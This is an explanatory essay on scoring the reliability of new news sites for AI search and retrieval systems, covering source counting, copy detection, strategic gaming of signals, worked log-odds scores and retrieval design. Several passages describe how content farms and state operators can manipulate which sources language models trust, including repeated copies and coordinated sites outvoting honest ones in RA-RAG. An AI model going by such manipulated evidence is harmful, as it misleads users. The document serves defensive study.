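1. State the claim narrowly, because two articles can share a source for one claim and not for another.
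2. Find the earliest page that makes it, using the system's own crawl dates, since a publisher can print any date it likes.
3. Follow credits, quotations and links from later pages back to what they relied on.
4. Group pages that share an operator.
5. Group pages that rely on the same wire story, press release, interview or study.
6. Count the groups.

Suppose nine pages report that a city will close a library. Four carry the same agency story, two belong to one operator, two repeat the mayor's press release, and one is by a reporter who attended the council meeting. That makes four independent groups, or three if the agency story also came from the press release. If each source is right 70% of the time, three independent groups give a probability of about 93% that the report is true, while counting all nine pages as independent would give 99.95%.

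*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) uses similar rules to grade AI search agents. Reposts, pages based on the same press release and paraphrases without new fact-gathering count as one source. Separate interviews, experiments or datasets count as separate sources, and an answer passes only if it cites at least two independent sources. Medical reviewers have long treated the clinical trial, not the paper, as the unit of evidence. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) notes this practice and reports that language models give too much credit to several papers from one trial.

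Grouping sites by operator isn't enough to count independent sources, because different outlets can publish nearly the same article. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, examined 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% were close copies of an article from another outlet. The true share is higher because their sample contained only about 28% of the collection, so the matching articles for many copies were missing.

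| Why the two articles matched | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Same news-agency story | 52 |
| Same owner | 40 |
| Other licensed material | 22 |
| Same press release | 8 |
| Republished by an aggregator | 1 |
| Detector error, such as matching login pages | 27 |

Only 40 of the 123 genuine matches came from outlets with the same owner, so a system that checked only for shared ownership would have missed about two-thirds of them.

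Grouping too many sources together also distorts the answer. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) gave four models the same words divided into records in different ways. Splitting material from one source into several records increased its influence by 10 to 33 percentage points, while merging four separate sources into one record reduced their influence by 9 to 32 points. Liu and colleagues recommend removing only the repeated details within each group and keeping those that differ.

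### Matching words and matching claims

Copy detectors usually compare wording. Metales and colleagues split each article into overlapping runs of five words and measured how many runs two articles shared. This caught 92% of reprints that had lost their agency credit, opening line and last third, but none of the 600 versions that three language models produced by rewriting 200 articles.

The researchers therefore tried comparing what the articles contained. For each later article, they measured the share of names, dates, numbers and quotations that did not appear in the earlier one. If the share was below 40%, they treated the article as a copy. They reasoned that a rewrite keeps the original's details, while a reporter who covers the same event separately usually adds another witness or another figure.

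The test of details caught between 81% and 91% of the rewrites, depending on the model, and wrongly flagged only one of 100 pairs of independent reports. Comparing overall meaning was less reliable because two independent reports of the same fire have nearly the same meaning. When each method was allowed to wrongly flag 5% of comparison articles, tools that compared meaning caught 46% to 75% of one model's rewrites, while the test of details caught 91%.

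The test caught 91% of the model's rewrites, but 74% when the model also had to invent a few details. It caught only 17% of cases where journalists had written their own articles from the same source, because journalists usually add details. It also doesn't check what an article says about the people it names, so it does not distinguish "the minister confirmed" from "the minister denied".

A copy that the test misses looks like a second source. If the test catches each copy 91% of the time and its misses are unrelated, there is a 61% chance that it misses at least one of ten copies. In practice, the misses were concentrated on a few articles that were hard to match, so the test missed a copy in only 3 of 20 sets of ten rewrites.

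Comparing articles doesn't help when separate outlets agree on a lie and each write their own version. A system then has to rely on registration, ownership and funding records.

### Whether language models discount repetition

Older and smaller models mostly don't discount copies on their own when they write an answer, so a system that uses them still needs the grouping. Metales and colleagues gave four models false claims about invented people, supported by reports from invented outlets. The table shows the share of claims that each model accepted.

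| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three copies and a note that they are one source | Three differently worded reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, so they had only the reports to judge by. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro responded strongly to the note, but it overreacted, rejecting claims that it often accepted from a single report. Its reaction to three different wordings is more worrying, because a content farm can produce those cheaply.

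Repetition can outweigh a source's reputation. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models conflicting facts about fictional people, places and organisations. The models generally preferred government sources, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. But when a social media user's version appeared twice, every model preferred it to the government's.

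Two copies of a fact produced a shift of 34 points when they came from different users and 30 points when they came from the same user. When the fact appeared once, credited to both users, the shift was only 6 points. The models were therefore responding mostly to repeated text, not to the number of users who stated the fact. Telling them to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. Fine-tuning one small model reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79% while preserving at least 72.5% of the model's original source preferences.

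Newer models can do much better when told how the reports depend on each other. Shao and colleagues told models how reliable each report was, which reports shared a source and how closely their errors were related. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then weighed the reports almost exactly as probability theory requires. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 gave three agreeing reports from one source a weight of 2.2, when the correct weight was 1.3.

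Instructing the two stronger models to count each source once made them perform worse in some cases. When three reports shared a source label but had independent errors, the instruction made the models discard good evidence. A system using such models should therefore describe how the sources are related and let the model weigh them.

It's less clear what strong models do without exact figures. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested 13 models on conflicting reports. Changing whether the reports rested on separate evidence shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 70 points and Claude Opus 4.7's by 55, but GPT-6 Sol's by less than one. GPT-6 Sol's choices completely followed the sources' track records. That may be reasonable when every source has a record, but new websites don't have one.

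For now, it seems safer to remove copies before the model sees them. Metales and colleagues tested this by inserting claims into real news articles and giving phi4 one report from each group of copies. The share of false claims it accepted fell from 67% to 14% when the copies were AI rewrites, and to 34% when the rewrites contained invented details. The share of true claims it accepted fell by about two percentage points. Llama 3.2, which relied more on repetition, accepted 10 points fewer true claims. Removing copies did not noticeably reduce the false claims either model accepted from outlets that colluded without copying.

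### Lone sources and true stories that spread

A claim with only one source can still be true. If only one reporter attends a council meeting, a rule requiring two independent sources would suppress the story because no one else could confirm it. In a simulation by Metales and colleagues, half of the true claims had just one original source. Accepting only claims that appeared to have two would have blocked that half, while still letting in 57% of copied lies because the copy detector missed some copies.

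The number of groups should therefore affect confidence but should not be a cut-off. A claim has a 90% chance of being true if it comes from one source that is right 90% of the time, but only 84% if it comes from two independent sources that are each right 70% of the time. If the 90% source contradicts 37 copies of one 70% source, its version has about a 79% chance of being true. Schuster and colleagues add that people with little power can be more credible than institutions on some subjects, and that institutions may drown them out.

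For a new site, though, nobody knows whether it belongs with the 90% sources or the 70% ones. The system can still report the claim, with the kind of note about its source that it uses during probation.

Discounting copies doesn't count against a story, so it isn't unfair to true stories that spread widely. A news agency's report republished on 500 sites is still as credible as the agency. It may deserve slightly more credibility, since editors who run a story sometimes check it, and setting the correlation between copies slightly below 1 allows for that. True stories also tend to attract more reporting, so the system should count independent sources again after a few days.

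Counting groups also helps credit the original source. If a small newsroom breaks a story and Prism News rewrites it, Prism's page joins the newsroom's group and adds no support of its own. The newsroom gets credit for the report as long as the system crawled its page first or can follow a link back to it.

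## Combining the signals and testing the score

A reputation system can draw on about ten signals for a new site, from its registration date to whether other outlets later confirm its stories. To combine them into one score, the system needs a weight for each signal, and it has to give less weight to signals that are easy to fake, before site operators start copying them.

### What each signal costs to fake

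In the table, a signal convicts if finding it is good evidence against a site, and acquits if finding it is good evidence in the site's favour. The prices are estimates of what an operator would pay to fake or hide the signal on one more site. Low means under $50, medium means $50 to $300, and high means more than $300, which a farm earning $5 a day can't make back if the system catches it after 60 days. The wait for earned links comes from *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues, 2026), which grades website signals by how long a phisher needs to change them. The other waits are estimates.

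| Signal | What it measures | Money | Waiting | Recurs for every site? | Convicts or acquits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration date | How long the name has existed | Low to medium | About a day, for an old name | Yes | Weak both ways |
| Effective age | How long the present operator has published | Low | Real time | The fee does, but all the sites can wait together | Acquits mildly |
| Expert rating | Editorial practices | High | Months | Yes | Both |
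| Article accuracy | Share of correct articles | Low | Days | Hardly | Convicts |
| AI-text detection | How the site produces its prose | Low | None | Hardly | Weak both ways |
| Links from trusted sites | Whether other editors found the site useful | Medium to high | Weeks to months if earned, days if bought | Yes | Acquits |
| Registration in a burst | Common operator | Almost nothing | A few weeks | No | Convicts |
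| Shared accounts and servers | Common operator | Low, plus daily work | None | Yes | Convicts |
| Staff who exist and answer | Whether anyone is accountable | Medium | Days | Partly, since one person can answer for several sites | Acquits, though stolen names convict |
| Stories that others confirm | Whether the site gathers news | High | Weeks | Yes | Acquits |

Most signals are useful in only one direction because a feature is often harder to change one way than the other. For a Twitter spam detector, *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) rates the cost to a spammer of lowering an account's tweet count as negligible and of raising it as medium. Similarly, a farm operator can easily avoid a registration burst, but nobody has a reason to fake one.

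Some of the best evidence against a site exists only because its operator made a mistake. Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026) reported that the advertising-security firm DoubleVerify had found more than 200 AI-made sites run by a single group, which had left its prompts exposed in the sites' code. Prompts like these are excellent evidence of a common operator, but they are easy to remove, so a site should get no credit for lacking them.

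Allagan and colleagues class domain age as a slow signal, which makes sense for phishing because most campaigns end within three days. A content farm's operator, however, has time to let a domain age.

### Discounting a signal for forgery

Suppose 60% of honest news sites and 5% of farms have domains more than five years old. The likelihood ratio, which compares how common a signal is in the two groups, is 60/5 = 12, or +3.6 in log-odds. Then suppose 40% of the farms without an old domain buy one. The share of farms with old domains rises to 5% plus 40% of the other 95%, which is 43%. The ratio falls to 60/43, or about 1.4, and the signal adds only +0.5 to the log-odds.

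In general, the discounted ratio is

h / (f + (1 − f)g),

where h is the share of honest sites that show the signal, f is the share of farms that show it without faking, and g is the share of the remaining farms that fake it. This ratio can never exceed 1/g. If one farm in ten fakes a signal, the signal can't be worth more than +3.3, however common it is among honest sites.

The price of the fake largely determines g, because an operator buys it only if the extra trust brings in more than the fake costs. The next table lists illustrative assumptions about how many farms would pay each price.

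| Price of an old domain | Farms that would buy one | Likelihood ratio | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 80% | 0.7 | −0.4 |
| $100 | 40% | 1.4 | +0.5 |
| $300 | 10% | 4.1 | +2.0 |

At $20, old domains become commoner among farms than among honest sites, and the signal starts to count against a site.

Re-measuring the ratio every few months doesn't solve the problem. If the system cuts the credit for old domains, operators stop buying them, and the next measurement shows a ratio close to 12 again. If the system then restores the full weight, the buyers will return. The weight should therefore reflect how operators would behave if old domains earned that much credit, which may differ from how they behave now.

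### Strategic classification

Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that admits pupils according to how many books their parents own. The number of books does predict success at school, but parents who know the rule can buy books and leave them unread.

The researchers modelled this as a game in which a player called Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting, and a player called Contestant can then pay to look different. Contestant gets 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, so turning a rejection into an acceptance is worth any cost below 2. If the costs fit on a single scale, like the price of extra books, an optimal rule for Jury is a single threshold on that scale, set 2 above the level it wants.

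Suppose the best dividing line between farms and honest sites is a set of signals that would cost $200 to reproduce, and acceptance is worth $100 to any operator. The system should then set the bar at $300. A farm with $150 worth of signals would need to spend another $150, more than acceptance is worth, so it gives up. But an honest newsroom with $250 worth has to spend $50 on signals it shouldn't need. Jury's payoff counts only correct decisions, so it leaves out that $50.

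Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 7,076 short reviews from the Brazilian social network Apontador, half of them spam. They counted a change as a loss to the spammer if it made the spam less useful. A spammer can add words without losing anything, but removing the web address or phone number brings in fewer customers. Their method beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed the rule only a little and the researchers had misjudged these losses. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) notes in a review of later work that accuracy still fell as gaming increased.

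The most useful signals for judging a political site are those its operator can't change without defeating the site's purpose. The operator of the Kalamazoo Beacon could spend an afternoon adding a few dozen AI-written weather reports to make the site look less devoted to Sean McCann, but couldn't stop the election stories from favouring him without giving up the reason for running it. A system should therefore judge the site by whom its election stories favour and ignore the filler.

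Some attempts to satisfy the rule make a site better. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions* also reviews work by Kleinberg and Raghavan on people who can respond to a rule by improving as well as by gaming it. An operator who hires an editor to fix mistakes only to raise a score still ends up with a more reliable site. The best signals are those that an operator can produce most easily by actually improving the site.

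#### Hiding the rule

Hardt and colleagues argue that keeping the weights secret, though seemingly easier, isn't a robust solution, because the rule can leak and outsiders can often work it out from its decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) adds that secrecy leads people to try to learn the rule and then game what they have learned.

Publishers already have reason to try to game the score, since a citation from a chatbot brings exposure. *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (2026) models publishers who keep adapting to systems that generate answers. Keeping the scoring method secret probably favours content farms, because an operator with 200 sites can vary one feature at a time and see which sites get cited, while a newsroom with one site can't.

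A reasonable compromise is to publish the signals that remain hard to fake even when everyone knows about them, such as confirmed reporting, and keep secret those that depend on a site operator making a mistake.

#### One cheap signal can undo the rest

Allagan and colleagues measured how much harm comes from relying on signals that are easy to change. They trained four kinds of model on 11,055 phishing and legitimate websites, with 30 signals for each site. Given one phishing site and one legitimate site, every model ranked the phishing site as more suspicious at least 97.9% of the time. They then let an attacker remove warning signs, and rated the effort of each change. A change that takes up to a day counted as 1 unit, and one that takes several weeks counted as 4.

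The median effort needed to get a detected phishing site past each model was only 2 units. More than 80% of the changes in these lowest-effort evasions involved three signals, all easy to alter. The median stayed at 2 in a test that kept eight signals, most of them slow to change. One of the eight was the security certificate, which an attacker can replace within a day.

If half of the detected sites can escape by making one change at the lowest price, the median cost of escape is that price under any model, so a more sophisticated model doesn't help. *Less is More* (2020) found the same weakness in detectors of malicious domains. Tampering had a catastrophic effect on them, but models that used only signals chosen for robustness were less affected.

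In a news score, signals that are cheap to buy may subtract points freely but should add very few. Otherwise an operator will buy those signals and skip the rest.

### Scoring two sites of the same age

We can use the log-odds method to compare the Kalamazoo Beacon in late October 2026 with a hypothetical honest newsroom that launched in the same city on the same day. Suppose that both use AI to draft articles and that nobody answers the Beacon's phone. The newsroom has an editor who answers the phone, a link from an established newspaper, and a story about the school budget that another outlet later confirmed independently.

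Both sites start with a score of −2, which means a 20% chance of being honest, and their age doesn't change it. The percentages are invented, and several come from earlier examples.

| Evidence | Honest new sites | Farms | Beacon | Newsroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| AI text detected | 35% | 95% | −1.4 | −1.4 |
| Editor answers the phone | 60% | 15% | −1.1 | +2.0 |
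| Registered in a burst | 2% | 16% | −3.0 | +0.2 |
| Election stories all favour one candidate | 2% | 8% | −2.0 | +0.1 |
| Link from a trusted site | 30% | 5% | −0.4 | +2.6 |
| Story confirmed by another outlet | 40% | 2% | −0.7 | +4.3 |
| **Total** | | | **−10.6** | **+5.8** |

These totals give the Beacon about a 1 in 1,550 chance of being honest and the newsroom a 98% chance. Those probabilities are too extreme for a five-week-old site.

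#### Signals that overlap

The last two signals often have the same cause, because a newspaper that follows up a small newsroom's story usually links to it. Adding 2.6 and 4.3 therefore counts much of the same evidence twice. The correct method is to count how often the two signals occur together.

| Link and confirmed story | Honest new sites | Farms | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 25% | 1% | +4.6 |
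| Confirmed story only | 15% | 1% | +3.9 |
| Link only | 5% | 4% | +0.3 |
| Neither | 55% | 94% | −0.8 |

The newsroom gets 4.6 points instead of 6.9, and its chance of being honest falls to 92%. The combined count also removes most of the value of a bought link, which earns only 0.3 points without reporting behind it.

Double counting can also give an honest site a low score. Suppose a web designer set up sites for the newsroom and nine other clients on one server in one morning. The burst of new sites alone lowers the newsroom's estimated chance of being honest from 92% to about 55%. If the system subtracts another 3 points for the shared server, the chance drops to 13%, even though both signals came from one decision by the designer.

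A model can learn how the signals overlap if there are enough labelled sites. Otherwise, it is safer to group signals by likely cause and count only the strongest in each group.

#### After the farm pays for a disguise

Suppose the Beacon's operator spreads out its registrations, pays someone to answer the phone and buys a link. The site still promotes McCann and does no reporting. With the weights above, and the link and the confirmed story counted together, its total rises from −10.3 to −2.9 and its estimated chance of being honest from less than 0.1% to 12%, a large improvement for very little money.

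Designers who expected this would have discounted the weights. For example, they might have assumed that 40% of the farms without a responsive editor would pay for one, that only 4% of farms would still register domains in bursts, and that 20% of the farms without a trusted link would buy one.

| Evidence | Disguised Beacon | Newsroom |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| AI text detected | −1.4 | −1.4 |
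| Editor answers the phone | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Not registered in a burst | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Whom the election stories favour | −2.0 | +0.1 |
| Link and confirmed story | 0.0 | +4.4 |
| **Total** | **−5.1** | **+1.4** |

The Beacon is back down to 3%. The newsroom's chance falls 19 percentage points to 73% because of what other people might fake. The formula would subtract 2.2 points from a site that has a link but no confirmed story, because farms would now be the main buyers of links. The table uses 0 instead so that a rival can't damage an honest site by buying links to it, the problem Google created with its Penguin update.

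The two sites are 6.5 points apart. Confirmed reporting accounts for 4.4 of those points and the slant of the election stories for the other 2.1. To close the gap, the operator would have to hire a reporter for each site or stop campaigning.

In the example, 55% of honest new sites have neither a link nor a confirmed story after five weeks. An honest site in this group that drafts with AI would score −3.5, an 8% chance of being honest, even if it did everything else right. A system that treated every site below 10% as a farm would reject it.

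### Keeping "unknown" apart from "bad"

A low score can mean that the system has found evidence against a site, or only that it has found little in its favour. The system should therefore store a label of good, bad or unknown with each score. A site should be labelled bad only if it has at least one convicting signal, such as a fabricated story, stolen staff identities or hidden common ownership. Missing signals alone should never be enough, so the newsroom at −3.5 would stay unknown.

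This has some theoretical support. *When In Doubt, Abstain* (Alkarmi, Huang and Liu, 2025) studies a classifier that may decline to decide. In its main example, contestants are spread evenly along a scale from −2 to 2, and those above 0 deserve acceptance. Each can raise their apparent position by up to a fixed distance. If the classifier accepts everyone who appears to be at or above 0, all the undeserving contestants within that distance of 0 will do so and get in.

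Suppose instead that the classifier declines to decide on anyone who appears to be within that distance of 0, on either side. The undeserving can no longer reach the accepted region, so they have no reason to try. If leaving a case undecided is a fifth as harmful as a mistake, the total harm falls by 80%. Alkarmi and colleagues also proved that the option to decline, used optimally, never makes the classifier perform worse, since it could still decide every case.

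Honest contestants bear some of the burden here too, because those just above 0 have to do extra work to reach the accepted region. A new website may have to publish for several more months, which is easy for a content farm and hard for a newsroom that is running out of money.

### Testing on sites the system has not seen

A score can do very well in a test and still fail on the new sites it is meant for. Kondrup and colleagues, who built the CrediBench maps of the web, split each month's labelled domains into 60% for training, 20% for tuning and 20% for testing. The test domains could be as old and as well known as the training ones. The links-only models also did much worse on the next month's map, so this kind of test is little evidence of how a score will do in later months.

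A fairer test for new sites would have four steps.

1. Choose a date and train only on labels that existed on that date.
2. Test on sites whose present operator started after it.
3. Keep all the sites of one operator on the same side of the split. If 30 of the 37 midterm sites were in the training data and 7 in the test, a model could pass by recognising the template.
4. Wait several months for evidence about the test sites, and have people check a random sample of those that nobody has rated. Raters mostly notice the sites that attract attention.

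#### Results by age and language

Overall accuracy can hide frequent errors on an important group of sites. A system that is right about 95% of 9,000 established sites and 60% of 1,000 new ones has an overall accuracy of 91.5%. Evaluations should therefore report results separately for sites under three months old, for older sites, and for each language.

The test also has to count the sites that a method refuses to rate. Kondrup and colleagues found that language models without web search refused 20% to 40% of domains, depending on the task, while models with web search refused about 5%. Leaving out refusals removes the hardest sites from the test, which makes a method look better.

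Small samples limit how finely anyone can break down the results. If a system wrongly flags none of 300 honest sites, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 1%. About five local news startups launch each month in the United States, so collecting 300 would take five years. A smaller language may never have that many, so a developer can't justify claiming a 1% rate for it.

#### An adversary with a fixed budget

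A test on existing farms measures how well a system catches operators who weren't trying to beat it. The next step is to give a team a budget and a deadline and count how many new sites it can get past the system. Allagan and colleagues use a similar measure, survival rate, which is the share of detected phishing sites that stay detected at each budget.

The budgets should match those of real opponents. A commercial farm might spend up to $300 a site. CJR traced $14 million in spending on the Metric Media network, or about $11,700 for each of its roughly 1,200 sites, though the money paid for much more than disguise. State operators can be even more patient. According to The Cipher Brief, Bloomberg in June 2026 reviewed 73 leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm under sanctions. The documents describe a plan for reference sites, media outlets and fake think tanks meant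 to influence which sources search engines and AI systems treat as reliable.

Counting how many fake sites a given budget can buy is a more informative test of the score than a pass or fail. A $10,000 budget buys 100 sites if a convincing disguise costs $100 per site, but only six if each site requires $1,500 of original reporting. No practical score will keep out all six, but six sites are much easier for people to investigate than 100.

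The team should play several rounds and see the results of each, since real publishers adapt. It should do this without putting false stories on the live web, as Antonakaki and Ioannidis did with their invented Telegram channels.

Making a score harder to fake can also make it misjudge more honest sites. Across four standard datasets unrelated to websites, the training method in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles* forced attackers to change their inputs an average of 2.78 times as much as ordinary training did. On one of those datasets, the false-positive rate rose from 2.6% to 7.4%. Error rates for fake and honest sites are therefore hard to interpret separately.

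### What a 1% error rate does to millions of sites

Kondrup and colleagues counted 6.2 million domains that appear on their December 2024 map but on neither of the two earlier ones. Some are new, and others are older sites that the crawler had missed or that had fallen below the researchers' minimum of three links. If nearly all are honest, a system with a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly flag about 62,000 of them in a month.

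NewsGuard was finding at most 500 new farms a month. If the system caught 90% of those, it would flag 450 farms along with the 62,000 honest domains, and fewer than 1 in 100 flags would be correct. With ten times as many farms, about 7% of flags would be correct.

The best way to reduce the number of false flags is to score only sites that present themselves as news. Suppose a first filter removes 99% of the honest domains and keeps all the farms. About 62,000 honest domains would remain. If the score wrongly flagged 1% of them, or 620, about 42% of all flags would be correct. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1%, 88% would be correct.

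That arithmetic assumes that the two stages make unrelated mistakes, which is doubtful. The domains most likely to wrongly pass a news filter are town newsletters, parish bulletins and company blogs, and a score trained on farms may well rate them poorly too. A person should look at a site before the system labels it bad, and the review team's capacity should determine how many sites the system flags.

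### Appeals

Some mistakes will get past the reviewers, so publishers need a way to object. If 5% of 62,000 wrongly flagged owners appealed and each case took half an hour, the appeals would take about 1,550 hours a month, or roughly ten full-time staff. With 620 wrong flags, they would take less than two working days.

Publishers can't easily notice that a chatbot never cites them, so a low number of appeals isn't evidence that the system works well. The system's owner should let publishers look up their label and the main reasons for it. These reasons can be specific about errors a publisher can correct, such as a past redesign mistaken for a change of ownership, without listing every technical trace.

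Content farms will appeal too, and a language model can easily write them a moving letter. Appeals should therefore depend on evidence that is hard to fake. A reviewer might speak to the editor and then ask the school board whether the newsroom's reporter attended its meeting. Each answer goes into the score as another signal. The reviewer should see the evidence before the score, so that a mistake in the original score doesn't influence the decision on the appeal.

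Reviewers should first handle appeals that arise during elections or come from counties with no other local news source, because speed matters most in those cases. Successful appeals also help test the score. If reviewers reverse many more decisions about Spanish-language sites than about English-language ones, the score probably treats Spanish-language sites unfairly, though the figures include only publishers who knew how to object.

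### When a score should expire

Scores become outdated as sites change, and likelihood ratios become outdated as operators adapt. A simple rule is to move each score back towards the starting level when no new evidence arrives. With a half-life of six months, the newsroom's score of +1.4 would fall halfway back to the starting level of −2 after six months without new evidence, reaching −0.3. If the newsroom kept publishing, it would keep producing new evidence and its score wouldn't fall.

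The same rule is too lenient for bad scores, because a farm could wait for its bad record to fade, just as it can wait for probation to end. Evidence about articles and links should fade, since both can improve. Evidence that an operator invented stories or stole journalists' names should not fade, and it should count against every site that operator runs.

*Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) studies a related system in which participants move up and down levels over time, and warns that such systems can disadvantage groups for whom effort is a greater burden. Websites should not have to publish a fixed number of stories each month to keep a good score, since a two-person newsroom may stop publishing for three weeks when one reporter falls ill.

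An honest publisher who buys a domain with a bad record should start at the same level as any other newcomer. Because a farm could falsely claim that its domain has been sold, the system should require proof of the sale and check whether the new site still shares accounts or servers with the seller's other sites.

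## Using reputation when a system retrieves sources

A retrieval system can use a site's reputation score to decide which pages to keep in its index, how to rank them, which passages to give the language model, how the model should weigh them, and what to tell the reader. Designers have four main tools for this, which differ in how they affect an honest new site when the score is wrong.

| Tool | What the system does | Where it fails | Cost of a mistake to an honest new site |
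|---|---|---|---|
| Hard filter | Drops pages from sites below a cut-off | Can leave nothing to answer from | The site vanishes, and its owner may never find out |
| Soft weight | Lowers the page's rank | Does nothing when there are no competing pages | Fewer citations on well-covered subjects |
| Cap per operator | Counts one operator's sites as a single source | Misses connections the system hasn't found | The site may lose its place to one wrongly grouped with it |
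| Visible doubt | Tells the reader what is unknown about the source | Readers can overlook it | An unflattering note that the publisher can see and dispute |

A hard filter makes sense for sites labeled "bad", because that label requires evidence such as stolen staff identities. Most new sites will be labeled "unknown", and the other three tools harm them less than a hard filter would.

Even a bad site is worth keeping in the index, as long as the system never cites it. Detecting copies depends on knowing which page appeared first, and finding sites run by the same operator requires old copies of pages and their code. If the crawler skips a content farm, the system may later mistake a rewrite of the farm's story for original reporting.

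### Filtering, ranking or telling the model

*Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* compared using source reputation as a filter, as a ranking weight and in notes to the model. The researchers built a dataset called CONFACT from claims that fact-checkers had already settled. They searched Google for each claim, kept the top ten pages, and selected the 611 claims that some pages supported and others refuted. Three open-weight models then judged whether each claim was true. The source ratings came from Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC).

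Of the 611 claims, 486 were false, so a program that called everything false would be right 80% of the time. Macro-F1 is a fairer measure because it averages a model's scores on the true claims and the false ones. A perfect score is 100.

| Where the ratings came in | Llama 3.1 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 66.1 | 70.8 |
| Filter: drop pages from low-rated sources | 66.3 | 71.0 |
| Ranking: add credibility to relevance | 62.8 | 67.8 |
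| Notes: describe each source to the model | 68.0 | 73.1 |

Notes worked best, but the gain was only about two points, and asking the models to reason step by step without ratings helped about as much. The filter made almost no difference, and weighting the ranking made results worse. The three methods ranked in the same order with the third model, Qwen-2.

Some sources had no MBFC rating, as is normal for a new site. For these, the researchers had a language model search the web and write a background note. When they used these notes to filter pages, the scores fell to 62.3 and 68.6, worse than ignoring reputation. When they gave the notes to the answering model, the scores rose to 69.3 and 73.5. If a judgement about a source is doubtful, it seems better to give it to the answering model than to filter pages with it, probably because the model can weigh it against what the page contains.

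The ranking formula shows why weighting can backfire. It is

score = relevance + β × credibility,

where β sets how much credibility counts. Suppose a farm's page has a relevance of 0.9 and a credibility of 0.2, while a newspaper's page has 0.6 and 0.9. With β at 0.3, the farm wins by 0.96 to 0.87. The newspaper wins only if β is above about 0.43, and a β that high also lifts reputable pages that barely address the question. Operators can raise relevance cheaply. The midterm network wrote many of its articles as questions and answers, which is close to the form in which people ask chatbots things.

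*Not All Contexts Are Equal* (Pan, Cao and colleagues, 2024) avoided this trade by grading each document on its relevance and its source, then using the lower grade. Relevance was graded high, medium or low, and dropped a level if the document was too old. A highly relevant page from a poor source therefore gets a low grade. A new site labelled "unknown" could get a medium source grade, which would place its highly relevant pages below those from good sources and above those from known farms.

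### Passages and caps per operator

A language model reads only a few passages for each answer, and giving it more doesn't reliably improve its answers. On the 287 CONFACT claims where human annotators also saw a conflict, doubling the evidence from five paragraphs to ten lowered Llama 3.1's score from 66.5 to 65.0 and raised Qwen-2's from 68.1 to 69.8. Cutting the evidence into single sentences gave lower scores, 57.5 for Llama 3.1 and 62.3 for Qwen-2, because sentences lose their context.

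If a system retrieves ten passages, a network of 37 sites can fill all ten places. A limit has to apply to the operator. Many search systems could limit how many passages come from one domain, but that wouldn't help here because each of the 37 sites has its own. Where the evidence of a common operator is strong, the network gets one place, and the system gives the other nine to other sources or leaves them empty if nothing else is relevant.

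A system can apply a cap without judging whether the operator is honest. The same cap applies to a respectable newspaper chain, but the chain loses little, because several of its papers carrying the same story are not independent sources.

### Estimating reliability by cross-checking

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) proposes RA-RAG, a system that estimates how reliable sources are by comparing them with one another, so nobody has to rate or label them first.

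1. Write a set of test questions, 200 in the experiments, and have the model answer each one separately from each source's documents. Discard answers that the documents don't support.
2. Give every source the same weight and let them vote on each question.
3. Score each source by the share of its answers that match the winning ones.
4. Turn the score into a weight, N × score − 1, where N is the number of sources, and vote again. Repeat until the weights settle.

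To answer a user's question, RA-RAG checks sources in order, starting with the most reliable, until it finds four with relevant information, then takes a weighted vote among them. With 1,000 sources, stopping at four cut the text the model had to process by 99% and lowered accuracy only from 78.0% to 76.8%. Using the four most reliable sources, whether or not they covered the subject, gave an accuracy of 68.9%.

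The main robustness test used nine invented sources. Reliable sources were right 90% of the time and hostile ones 10%, and each source covered about 60% of the questions. The table shows accuracy on one question set with the Llama 3 model.

| Hostile sources out of nine | RA-RAG | Equal votes | Ordinary retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 74% | 61% |
| 4 | 70% | 63% | 46% |
| 5 | 67% | 56% | 41% |
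| 7 | 56% | 33% | 29% |

With seven hostile sources, RA-RAG did as well as a version that knew each source's true reliability. The model without any sources got 25%.

#### When one operator runs most of the sources

Two reliable sources could outvote seven hostile ones in this test because the hostile sources didn't cooperate. Each one that published something false picked one of nine wrong answers at random. On an average question, the seven hostile sources cast about 3.8 false votes, spread over those nine answers, while the right answer got about 1.5 votes. Counting all votes equally still got only a third of the questions right. But when both sources in a pair answered a question, the two reliable sources agreed about 81% of the time, and two hostile ones only about 10%. The reliable sources therefore matched the winning answers more often, and each round of voting gave them more weight.

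Sites run by one operator would all repeat the same lie. The researchers didn't test that case, but the method's formulas show what would happen. Suppose four honest newspapers and five sites with one operator all answer the 200 test questions. The operator's sites copy accurate news for 180 of them and tell the same lie on the other 20. The lies win the first vote five to four, so the operator's sites score 100% and the newspapers score 90%. Each operator site then gets a weight of 8 and each newspaper 7.1, and the lies win the next vote too. When a user asks about one of those 20 subjects, RA-RAG consults the four sources it has scored as most reliable, which all belong to the operator and give the same false answer.

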